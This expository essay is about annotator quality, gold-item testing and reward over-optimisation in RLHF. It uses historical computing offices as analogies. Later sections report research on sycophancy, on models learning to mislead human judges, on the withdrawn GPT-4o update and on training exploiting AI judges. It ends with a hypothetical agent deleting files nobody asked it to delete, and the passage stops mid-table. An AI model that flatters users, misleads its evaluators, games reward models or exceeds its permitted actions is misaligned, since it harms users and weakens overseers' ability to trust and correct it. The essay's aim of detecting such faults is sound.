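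OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the test. Five engineers also separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent of the test. The engineers formed their own judgments before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true share may be higher.

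Here the weak step came earlier, when the test's makers collected tasks automatically from the history of software projects. Programmers had written the original tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. In one task, the description specified a single space while the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because one of its systems had scored 31 on this test in a public ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Still, the best models' pass rate of 80.3 per cent supports the view that something was wrong. If 34.1 per cent of tasks are broken, only 65.9 per cent are sound, so at least 14 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

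### Version records

A correction helps only the people who receive it. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large set of trigonometric tables from 1596, had an error that ran through its first 86 pages. The mathematician Pitiscus recalculated them, and the corrected pages appeared in 1607, but by then most copies had been sold. In 1778 Schulze copied the faulty pages into his own tables because the library in Berlin had an uncorrected copy. According to Lardner, readers could recognise the corrected version by its worn type and poorer paper, or by a new error on page 7, where two words were swapped.

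Version numbers are an easier solution. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, went through ten versions between January 2025 and February 2026. Correcting the questions can change a score by 7 to 10 points, so readers can compare two models fairly only if they know which version of the test was used for each.

For training data, the record must also show which models used each version. Suppose a manager discovers that 12,000 labels were based on a faulty rule. If the record shows that only the third and fourth reward models trained on them, the team can leave the first two alone. It can then trace which language models the third and fourth helped to train, and whether anyone used those language models' answers as demonstrations for other models.

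### Corrections after training

Replacing a label does not change a model that has already learned from it. Similarly, some seven-place logarithm tables omitted Vlacq's wrong digit but kept the rounding error it had caused. To remove the effect of faulty preference labels, a team would have to retrain the reward model on corrected data, then repeat the reinforcement learning from a copy of the language model saved before the faulty reward model influenced it.

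Adding correct labels is a poor substitute for fixing the wrong ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels favour the dangerous advice about the fuse and 100 favour the safe answer. Correcting 800 of the wrong labels would raise the safe share to 90 per cent. If the team left the wrong labels in place, it would have to add 8,000 safe ones to reach the same share.

Correcting a test has the same limitation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact details from some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which must have been in their training data. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 reproduced the name from the software's release notes. Rewriting the description would make the task fairer to other models, but GPT-5.2 would still have been trained on the answer. A team that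 wants an uncontaminated measurement needs new questions that it has kept private.

If full retraining costs too much, a team can train the existing model further on corrected examples and then test for the specific fault, though the result is less certain. If the model gives no dangerous advice in response to 500 new questions about blown fuses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 in a million answers.

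## Selecting, paying and testing the workers

A model trained on wrong labels is expensive to repair, so it makes sense to get labels from people who make few mistakes. The computing offices found and kept such people in different ways. Managers of feedback pipelines can do the same, and can also measure each person's accuracy by mixing items with known answers into the work.

### Piece rates and salaries

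Maskelyne paid for finished tables, however long they took. In 1773 a computer earned £6 5s for each month of the Nautical Almanac, according to Colonial Williamsburg, or £75 for a full year's tables. A computer who hurried would have earned more per hour, but a comparer checked every month's figures against another person's and would soon have found careless work. A company that pays per label and checks one label in fifty gives annotators the same reason to hurry but is much less likely to catch careless work.

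The computers eventually lost work because they were too fast. By 1793 they were so far ahead that the Almanac was in print ten years early, and the Board of Longitude suspended computing for more than four years. Mary Edwards, who depended on the work, joined the others in appealing for lost wages and received £34, less than the pay for six months of tables at the 1773 rate. People who lose income by finishing early have good reason to work more slowly next time, although there is no evidence that Edwards did.

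Maskelyne found Edwards other computing work during the gap. The historian Mary Croarken, in a passage reprinted in Oikofuge's *Rebekah Higgitt (Ed.): Maskelyne*, credits him with providing "long-term stable employment for those with families to support", though she also calls him a hard taskmaster. The office benefited when experienced people stayed. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, Edwards, for example, helped to teach new computers, including her daughters.

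Prony paid annual salaries, which in late 1794 ranged from 1,400 livres for the lowest of seven classes to 6,000 for Prony. In September 1795 one of the computers, Louis Saget, wrote to ask for a raise. He claimed to calculate 200 logarithms a day and to be one of the best computers, yet he earned 2,600 francs while others earned 3,400. Prony raised his salary to 3,000 francs.

Roegel repeats a contemporary report that 15 computers together produced 600 results a day. That is 40 each, or 80 if the report counted each duplicated logarithm once. Saget's 200 a day was therefore either exceptional or exaggerated, and it does not measure his accuracy. Each run of 200 logarithms ended at a pivot, and some computers' names appear in the tables. Prony's office could therefore have checked accuracy by counting how many of each person's runs failed to match the pivot, though it is not clear that anyone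 did.

Prony also had to keep the staff he had trained. In December 1795 he asked the government not to take a number of them, including some men in their twenties, into the army.

### Training and promotion in New York

As a relief project, the Mathematical Tables Project had to take everyone who came through the door, including people who forgot to carry the ten or could not concentrate, according to the notes in *David Grier, Lessons from the Ancient History of Crowd Sourcing*. Blanch therefore selected people after they had started work. Rankin describes how Blanch watched them do addition and moved the more capable ones on to subtraction and multiplication.

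The most skilled workers joined the Special Computing Group, which had its own room and machines. Nearly all its members were women, and by Grier's account everyone wanted to join. The project began to offer lunch-hour courses in the necessary skills, and people who completed them could also find better jobs elsewhere. The MAA article confirms the lunch-hour seminars and adds that many of the people who wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a very successful reference book published in 1964, learned their skills on the project.

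It is harder to tell how many ordinary computers rose this way. Milton Abramowitz, whose career is well documented, joined in 1938 and later ran the laboratory that succeeded the project. But he already had a degree and belonged to the technical planning staff, according to Boisvert and Lozier's *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a short history of the book of that name. His career is therefore better evidence that the project trained mathematicians than that it turned relief workers into them.

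Some scientists would have preferred a different workforce. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that the government should spend the money on fellowships, and guessed that the budget for 450 workers could support up to 30 mathematics students, or one for every 15 workers. Fifteen workers with good worksheets would surely have added more columns of figures than one student, but the student would have been more useful for designing the worksheets. Feedback pipelines face the same choice between many workers with less training and a few specialists. A company doesn't need electricians to compare the tone of two answers about kettles.

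Schooling is also an unreliable guide to who will be good at the work. Mary Clem, a computer at Iowa State's statistical laboratory, had only a high-school education but devised a system of "zero checks" for detecting errors, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A trial on real items would probably have shown her ability sooner than an application form.

### From 450 people to 60

According to the notes of Grier's talk, the project shrank from 450 people to 120, and then to about 60 by 1946, but was supposedly "as efficient" at each size. The notes include no output figures, and it is unclear whether "efficient" refers to total output or output per person. If the claim is correct and refers to total output, 60 trained people did the work of 450, which would be a good reason for managers of annotators to prefer a small, skilled team.

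Roegel lists publication dates for the project's 28 main volumes, and these allow a rough check. Sixteen appeared from 1939 to 1942 and seven from 1943 to 1946. The project had 300 to 450 people in the first period and published one volume a year for every 75 to 113 of them. It had 60 to 120 people in the second and published one a year for every 34 to 69. Output per person seems to have risen, while total output of these tables fell by more than half.

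Even this comparison is unreliable. The larger group had probably calculated some of the volumes that appeared in 1943, but the later group spent much of its time on military calculations that are not on the list. The volumes also differed in difficulty. The early project was a poor baseline because, as Roegel notes, its purpose was more to keep people busy than to finish quickly.

Training did not cause all the gain either. When WPA funding ended in early 1943, the project had to cut its staff, and the people it kept were presumably among the best. They also had better machines. In 1940, half of the more than 300 computers still worked with paper and pencil. In a 1973 interview excerpted in MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch*, Blanch recalled that the wartime group was much smaller but had expertise and equipment, even IBM machines. The National Bureau of Standards' *Projects and Publications of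 the National Applied Mathematics Laboratories* (1948) lists one large table whose computations the successor laboratory had completed on IBM equipment.

The history therefore supports keeping skilled people, but it can't show how much a course improves their work. A manager can measure this by offering the course to half of the annotators, chosen at random, and giving everyone the same items and software afterwards. The same design would test a change in pay, but it needs many people. Suppose annotators err on 10 per cent of items on average, and individual error rates typically differ from this by four points. With 20 people in each group labelling 500 items each, a difference between the groups would have to be about 2.6 points or more to be distinguishable from chance. Giving each person more items would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

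### What a gold test can detect

A gold item is an item with a known answer, which the software mixes in with ordinary work so that annotators can't tell it apart. If a worker errs on a share e of items, the probability of exactly k errors on n gold items is:

P(k errors) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

Suppose a manager gives each annotator 30 gold items and fails anyone with three or more errors. Adding up the probabilities of zero, one and two errors gives the chance of passing. The first row of the table shows the chance of failing, and the other rows show two alternatives:

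| Test | Worker who errs 5% of the time | Worker who errs 10% | Worker who errs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, fail at 3 errors | 19% fail | 59% fail | 96% fail |
| 30 items, fail at 4 errors | 6% | 35% | 88% |
| 60 items, fail at 6 errors | 8% | 56% | 99% |

The first test rejects nearly all the poor workers but also almost one good worker in five. Allowing one more error rejects fewer good workers but accepts more poor ones, and only a longer test can reduce both kinds of mistake.

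Whether the first test is good enough depends on who takes it. If 80 of 100 applicants make errors 5 per cent of the time and the other 20 make them 20 per cent of the time, the test will reject about 15 of the good applicants and 19 of the poor ones. The average error rate will fall from 8 per cent among all applicants to 5.2 per cent among those who pass. That is a good result if there are plenty of applicants, but rejecting 15 good ones is expensive if they are skilled workers, such as electricians, who are hard to replace.

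Repeating the test causes more damage. If the manager gives it every week and dismisses anyone who fails once, a worker with a 5 per cent error rate has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten weeks. It would be better to judge workers on their total results over several weeks.

Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, explain why the number of items matters. A worker with one error in three items and a worker with ten errors in 30 have the same measured error rate, but the first may just have been unlucky. By the standard formula they use, the first worker's true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 79 per cent, and the second's from 19 to 51 per cent. To measure such a rate to within five percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence, a manager would need about 240 items.

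Gold items can take a long time to accumulate. If they make up 5 per cent of the work, an annotator has to label 600 items to reach 30 of them. Someone with a 20 per cent error rate will have made about 114 mistakes on real items by then. A qualifying test would prevent most of these mistakes, but people may take more care when they know they are being tested, so a manager needs both the test and the gold items.

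### How gold items go wrong

Annotators who work for months will start to recognise gold items, and they may share the answers. If someone who errs 20 per cent of the time knows the answers to half the gold items, they will err on only 10 per cent of them, and their chance of failing the first test will drop from 96 to 59 per cent. If they know three-quarters of the answers, it will drop to 19 per cent, the same as for a good worker. A sudden improvement on gold items without improvement on other checks is a reason to replace the gold items.

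Gold items also become outdated. A change to the guideline or to the facts can make an old answer wrong, and annotators who give the new correct answer will then lose points. If three of the 30 answers are out of date, a perfect annotator will fail every time. When many otherwise accurate people miss the same gold item, it makes sense to check the item before blaming them.

The most serious problem is probably that gold items tend to be easy. Managers choose items on which experts agree, and these are often the obvious ones. An annotator who errs on 2 per cent of easy items and 30 per cent of hard ones will fail only about 2 per cent of the gold items if they are all easy, but will get 16 per cent of the real work wrong if half of it is hard.

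The remedy is to write gold items around known mistakes. In the kettle example, one gold item could pair a curt but safe answer with a friendly one that recommends a stronger fuse, and another could pair a curt, dangerous answer with a friendly, safe one. Someone who always chooses the friendly answer would get the first wrong and the second right. The test should leave out questions of taste, since failing people for an unusual preference would only make the remaining annotators more alike.

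### Estimating error rates without known answers

A manager who has no gold items can still learn something from how often workers agree. Dawid and Skene's method does this, and Joglekar and colleagues developed an alternative that also shows how uncertain each estimate is. In the simplest version, three workers answer the same two-way questions. If q₁₂ is the share on which workers 1 and 2 agree, and q₁₃ and q₂₃ are the shares for the other pairs, then:

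error rate of worker 1 = ½ − √[(q₁₂ − ½)(q₁₃ − ½) / (2(q₂₃ − ½))]

Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 86 per cent of items, workers 1 and 3 on 72.5 per cent, and workers 2 and 3 on 70 per cent. The formula gives worker 1 an error rate of 5 per cent. Swapping the agreement rates in the formula gives 10 per cent for worker 2 and 25 per cent for worker 3. Worker 3, who agrees least with the other two, is therefore the least accurate.

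Such estimates need a lot of data. With 100 shared items, Joglekar and colleagues' method gives a range of 0 to about 24 per cent for worker 1's true error rate. Even with 1,000 items, the upper limit is about 12 per cent. A manager who dismissed workers based on 100 shared items would often dismiss the wrong ones.

The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated, which was not true in the three datasets that Joglekar and colleagues used to test it, because all workers made more errors on hard items. The calculated ranges still contained the measured error rates about as often as they should, except for students' marking of one another's coursework, where ranges with less than 70 per cent confidence were slightly too narrow. But difficulty is a fairly mild source of shared error. If two of three annotators always copy the same chatbot, the formula will rate the third as the inaccurate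 one, as Dawid and Skene's method would. Gold items can expose this, which is a good reason to keep some even when agreement data are plentiful.

### Inspecting a sample of finished work

In sampling inspection, an inspector checks a random part of a batch of real work, instead of planted items, and uses the result to decide what to do with the rest. This is much cheaper than duplicate computation. Factories developed the method for manufactured goods, and in 1941 W. Edwards Deming and Leon Geoffrey described its use on clerical work at the US Census Bureau.

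For example, an inspector could read 50 labels from each batch of 1,000. If no more than two are wrong, the inspector corrects them and accepts the batch. Otherwise the inspector reads the other 950 as well. Assuming that the inspector makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Wrong labels in the batch | Chance of accepting it after 50 | Labels read, on average | Wrong labels left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
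| 20 | 92% | 125 | 18 |
| 50 | 54% | 487 | 26 |
| 100 | 11% | 894 | 11 |

Batches of middling quality leave inspection with the most errors. A batch with 100 errors usually fails and gets a full check, while a batch with 50 errors passes more than half the time. The inspector's workload rises steeply as the number of errors grows, so the arrangement also gives a manager a financial reason to train people.

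The sample is drawn from the annotators' ordinary work only after they have finished, so they can't recognise the inspected items or pass on the answers. However, the method depends on the inspector's judgment. An inspector who likes friendly answers as much as the annotators do will accept a batch full of dangerous ones, so the inspector should label the sample without seeing the annotators' choices.

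It seems sensible to vary the share of labels inspected according to each annotator's record. Reviewers might inspect half of a new annotator's labels, but only 2 per cent for someone with a year of good results. The share should never fall to zero, because people get tired and guidelines change.

### Reviewers and promotion

It makes sense to choose inspectors who have shown they can do the work. Mary Edwards, for example, had been a computer in her own name for 25 years when she stood in as a comparer.

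Locu, a company that turned restaurant menus and other price lists into structured data, built an online hierarchy on this principle. *Reducing Error in Context-Sensitive Crowdsourced Tasks* (Haas, Greenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Entry-level workers typed up each document. Reviewers corrected some of the results, gave feedback and could ask for changes before approving a task. They also sometimes reviewed each other. Managers settled disagreements and trained people. Locu promoted its best workers to reviewer, expecting them to catch more errors and care more about the job.

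The company could not have every menu done twice because the work took too long and two people's versions were hard to compare. Splitting menus into small pieces would have caused errors, since a list of toppings at the top of a pizza menu could change the prices at the bottom. Long answers and records of an AI system's work pose the same problems.

Reviewers could read only some of the tasks, so Locu trained a model to predict which ones contained the most errors. It learned from several hundred thousand tasks that reviewers had already corrected, using facts about both the task and the worker. With the same review budget, the company caught 23 per cent more errors than with random selection.

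That gain is useful but modest. The model counted a line as wrong if a reviewer had changed it, so it could not learn about mistakes that reviewers missed. Haas and colleagues recommend spending part of the budget on checking randomly chosen tasks, to give the model new examples. Random checks also protect workers. If the model sends one person's tasks for review more often, reviewers will find more of that person's errors, and a manager who counts errors without allowing for this will think the person's work has got worse.

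The evidence for the hierarchy itself is weaker, because Locu never compared it with another way of organising the work. The 23 per cent shows the value of choosing tasks well, but not whether promoting reviewers helps.

### Speed, security and accuracy

Modern labelling contracts can leave annotators in much the same position as the Almanac's computers in 1793. When a contract like the six-week one in Lambert's textbook ends, the annotators may run out of work just when they have become good at it.

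Short contracts can therefore raise the error rate even if everyone is conscientious. If a new annotator errs on 20 per cent of the first 500 items and 5 per cent of the rest, their average error rate will be 12.5 per cent if they leave after 1,000 items and 5.75 per cent if they stay for 10,000.

Piece rates add to the problem when the company checks little of the work. If a job pays $1 per label, a careful annotator who does 20 an hour and gets 5 per cent wrong earns $20, while a hasty one who does 40 and gets 15 per cent wrong earns $40. A deduction of $5 for every error would reverse this, leaving the careful annotator with $15 an hour and the hasty one with $10. But if the company checks only one label in ten, it would have to deduct $50 for each error it finds to have the same effect. A careful annotator could then lose two and a half hours' pay over one slip, or over a gold item whose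 reference answer is wrong. Many good annotators would refuse such terms. An hourly wage with a modest bonus for accuracy, and a way to appeal, seems fairer and more likely to keep them.

There is also a good case for open and flexible work. Mary Edwards could compute for the Almanac because she could work at home and Maskelyne judged her by her tables. After Mary died in 1815, her daughter Eliza continued the work until the government moved it to a civil service office in London, and the civil service did not employ women. The new posts may have been more secure, but they excluded someone with years of experience. Flexible work also suits specialists who have other jobs. An electrician could judge 300 difficult pairs in a few days, at a good rate, without taking a permanent post.

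A pipeline can use both arrangements. Regular annotators and reviewers, whose skill grows with practice, would have steady hours and a route to promotion. Specialists would come in for questions that only they could answer. Anyone could apply for either role by doing a paid trial on real items. The company would give reasons when it turned someone down, so that a good annotator who had failed the trial by bad luck could try again.

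## Guarding against errors that training exploits

People copied Vlacq's misprinted logarithm into later books, but it remained the same error in the same entries. A consistent fault in annotators' judgment can grow, because training makes a model write more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including any dangerous answers that score highly by mistake.

### How a slight bias grows

Suppose a user writes, "My kettle keeps blowing its fuse, so I think I need a stronger one." The model can agree, which is dangerous, or correct the user. Suppose also that annotators comparing the two answers choose the agreeing one 55 per cent of the time because it sounds friendlier. A reward model that fits these labels will score agreeing answers 0.2 points higher.

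Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealised formula for what reinforcement learning does with such scores:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the training, or how hard it pushes towards high scores. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 55/45. If the model agreed 20 per cent of the time before training, the results are:

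| Strength of training (β) | New answers that recommend a stronger fuse | New labels that favour such an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 43% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |

For the last column, annotators compare random pairs of the model's new answers. They judge no worse than before, still choosing the dangerous answer in 55 per cent of mixed pairs. But at a strength of 20, both answers are dangerous in 87 per cent of pairs, so whichever one the annotators choose is dangerous.

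The same thing can happen with a slight preference for longer or more confident answers, but only if the model already writes such answers. If it recommended a stronger fuse only once in 10,000 answers, a strength of 10 would raise that to about seven in 10,000.

Collecting more votes doesn't help. If nine annotators judge each mixed pair and the manager keeps only the majority's choice, 62 per cent of the labels favour the dangerous answer instead of 55. The score gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, and at a strength of 10 the model gives dangerous advice 97 per cent of the time instead of 65. Keeping every vote avoids this exaggeration, but the extra votes then only measure the bias more precisely.

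Bias can also come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who work under stress may start to prefer different answers. If the same conditions shift everyone's preferences in the same direction, the result is another shared error. The two researchers have not yet tested this hypothesis on annotators.

### Evidence that labels reward agreement

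Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, for example by flattering them or agreeing with their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choices.

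Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, so the 55 per cent in the kettle example represents a realistic bias.

Sharma and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. But when the researchers optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

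Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. For each of a set of questions in which the user had stated a false belief or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. A reward model can therefore make a model more honest on average but less honest on a large minority of questions, which a manager needs to identify.

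### Faults in the reward model itself

Training can also exploit faults that no annotator has. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimised a language model against those models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

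When the researchers generated several answers and kept the best, the gain in gold score followed this formula:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were hardly better than chance.

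Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on preference labels. Correcting for length did not fix it and may have made it worse.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition, so the fall in its score measured the gap between the reward model and the gold model it imitated. In real work, the annotators' judgments also differ from the truth. Asking annotators about the new answers will reveal where the reward model differs from them, because they will dislike answers it scores highly, but it won't reveal their own errors, because they will increasingly like the answers that exploit those errors.

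### When people approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this second gap. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of such answers and another trained on general preference labels. For the programs, they rewarded passing each program's two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

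The researchers then had 35 people judge story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

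Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained models supported wrong answers about stories with more convincing invented quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the stories. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When the three researchers reran one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they no longer saw the reward rise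 while accuracy fell.

The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The story results are therefore poor evidence about well-run training, but they suggest what can happen when the judge cannot check an answer. An annotator who knows nothing about fuses is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story.

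### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A clearer case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week by OpenAI's count. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

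The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, and they liked it. But training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users, so their approval was weak evidence of quality, much as agreement between two logarithm tables copied from Vlacq is weak evidence that either is correct. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

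### Sycophancy in current models

Models are still sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement over five messages. The models tended to give in. They would probably do so less often in ordinary use, since the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and preferred versions on which another model had failed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it. There has been only a small upward trend since 2024, which could be due to chance.

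Preference labels may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. After learning from demonstrations, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

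This is good evidence that preference labels aren't the only cause, but they may still contribute. Other AI models that had been through preference training wrote many of the demonstrations, so annotators' bias may have entered through those demonstrations. The chosen answers in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why studies of sycophancy reach different conclusions. The researchers measured two sycophantic behaviours in 13 versions of open models. Models already deferred to a claim in the question before they had learned to act as assistants. They learned to give up a correct answer when the user objected mostly in later training, and this behaviour had already appeared after training on demonstrations. Preference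 training then increased it in one family of models and reduced it in another. A manager who wants to reduce sycophancy should therefore check the demonstrations as well as the preference labels.

### Fresh labels

The simplest remedy for a faulty reward model is to keep collecting labels during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a cycle in which developers collect comparisons, train a reward model, optimise the language model against it, and start again with the new model's answers. If training has pushed answers to 900 words but annotators have only judged answers of up to 300, new labels will show whether they like the longer ones.

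Fresh labels can also show when to stop training. Suppose the reward model predicts that the new model's answers will beat the old ones in 70 per cent of pairs, but annotators judge 200 pairs and prefer the new answers in only 55 per cent. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the reward model has probably become unreliable on the new answers.

This remedy closes the first gap but not the second. In the kettle example, both answers are dangerous in 42 per cent of the new pairs after training at a strength of 10. Annotators need an option to reject both, and some pairs should include a safe answer written by an electrician. It may also help if the person who wrote a question doesn't label the answers to it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who do both will favour answers that share their misconceptions, but they have not tested this.

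### Slow expert checks

To find the second gap, a manager has to compare ordinary labels with the judgments of people who have the time and knowledge to be right. In each round of training, annotators could judge a random sample of answers at their usual speed, and specialists could check the same answers without a time limit. The key measure is how often annotators approve answers that the specialists find wrong.

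Measuring accuracy alone can miss an increase in the number of wrong answers that get past annotators. Suppose training reduces the share of wrong answers from 20 to 15 per cent, but annotators now approve 65 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 41. The number of wrong answers they approve then rises from 82 to 98 per thousand answers.

About 100 wrong answers before training and 100 after would be enough to detect a rise of that size. If one answer in five is wrong, specialists would have to check about 500 answers each time to find that many. That is expensive, but much cheaper than having specialists label all the training data.

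The team should keep the specialists' judgments of these answers out of the training data. If it trains on them, the model may learn what persuades the specialists, which would make their approval less useful as a check. The team should also decide beforehand what will happen if specialists and ordinary users disagree. In April 2025, OpenAI had opinions from both testers and users, but no rule that let the testers' doubts stop the release.

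### Automatic checks, written rules and limits

When a program can verify an answer, a model gains nothing by being persuasive. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated human judgment. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. But the check has to cover what matters. The programming reward in the main experiment was also automatic, and it relied on two simple tests that many faulty programs could pass.

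Written principles help with questions that no program can check. A guideline could state that an answer loses if it repeats a user's factual mistake, however kindly. Instructions can also be given directly to a model, but the model may over-correct. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, the models became cold towards the user instead of deferring. Rules about honesty and warmth therefore need separate tests. A rule also does little if nobody measures compliance. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

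Another option is to limit how far training can go. Teams commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping early and did not give a better gold score for the same amount of change, although they warn that other settings might give a different result. In the kettle example, stopping at a strength of 5 instead of 20 would cut the share of dangerous answers from 93 per cent to 41 per cent, which is still twice the original rate.

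Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise limit, a penalty that applies only when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the kettle example, a penalty of 0.2 points would cancel the bias exactly and keep dangerous answers at 20 per cent. However, agreement is hard to detect reliably. If the detector recognises "you're right" but not a cheerful explanation of how to fit the stronger fuse, training will favour the explanation.

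### Whether AI feedback removes the problem

The best argument for replacing annotators with AI judges is that a judge can follow a written rule without getting tired or wanting to be polite. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for non-human feedback. AI judges could well reduce a particular human bias, but the model in training will then be rewarded for exploiting the judge's faults instead.

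*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows training exploiting judges' errors. The researchers trained models against small AI judges and had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score the results. All the trained models eventually earned very high scores from the judges they were trained against. When those judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. When they reasoned first, its scores peaked higher and fell less, but they still fell as training continued.

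One clear advantage of AI judges is that a team can test them thoroughly before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known weaknesses a model will learn to exploit, so that teams can screen judges in advance. For the kettle question, a team could take 500 safe answers and 500 dangerous ones, insert a compliment to the user in each dangerous answer, and see how many verdicts change. Doing the same with annotators would take days, and they would soon notice the pattern.

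A team can also use a second AI judge only to check the results of training, provided it doesn't share the training judge's mistakes. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores fall, the team should stop training and have specialists read the answers on which the two judges differ most. If both scores rise, the specialists should still read a random sample, because both judges may be giving high scores to the same wrong answers.

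## Organising people to review the work of capable models

Specialists can learn a lot from a random sample of answers when the answers are short and mistakes are fairly common. Oversight reviewers, who examine what an AI system has done, may have neither advantage. Serious faults can be so rare that a reviewer reads for days without finding one, and some of the work takes too long to redo as a check.

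### One faulty record in a thousand

Suppose an AI agent has done 100,000 jobs in customers' accounts and kept a record of each. In 100 of them it did something seriously wrong, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 sound records. That produces about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 26 is real.

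The table compares this with three other arrangements, assuming that every reviewer is equally good and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Faults found | False alarms | Records read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 80 | 1,998 | 100,000 |
| A second reviewer rereads the flagged records, and both must flag | 64 | 40 | 102,078 |
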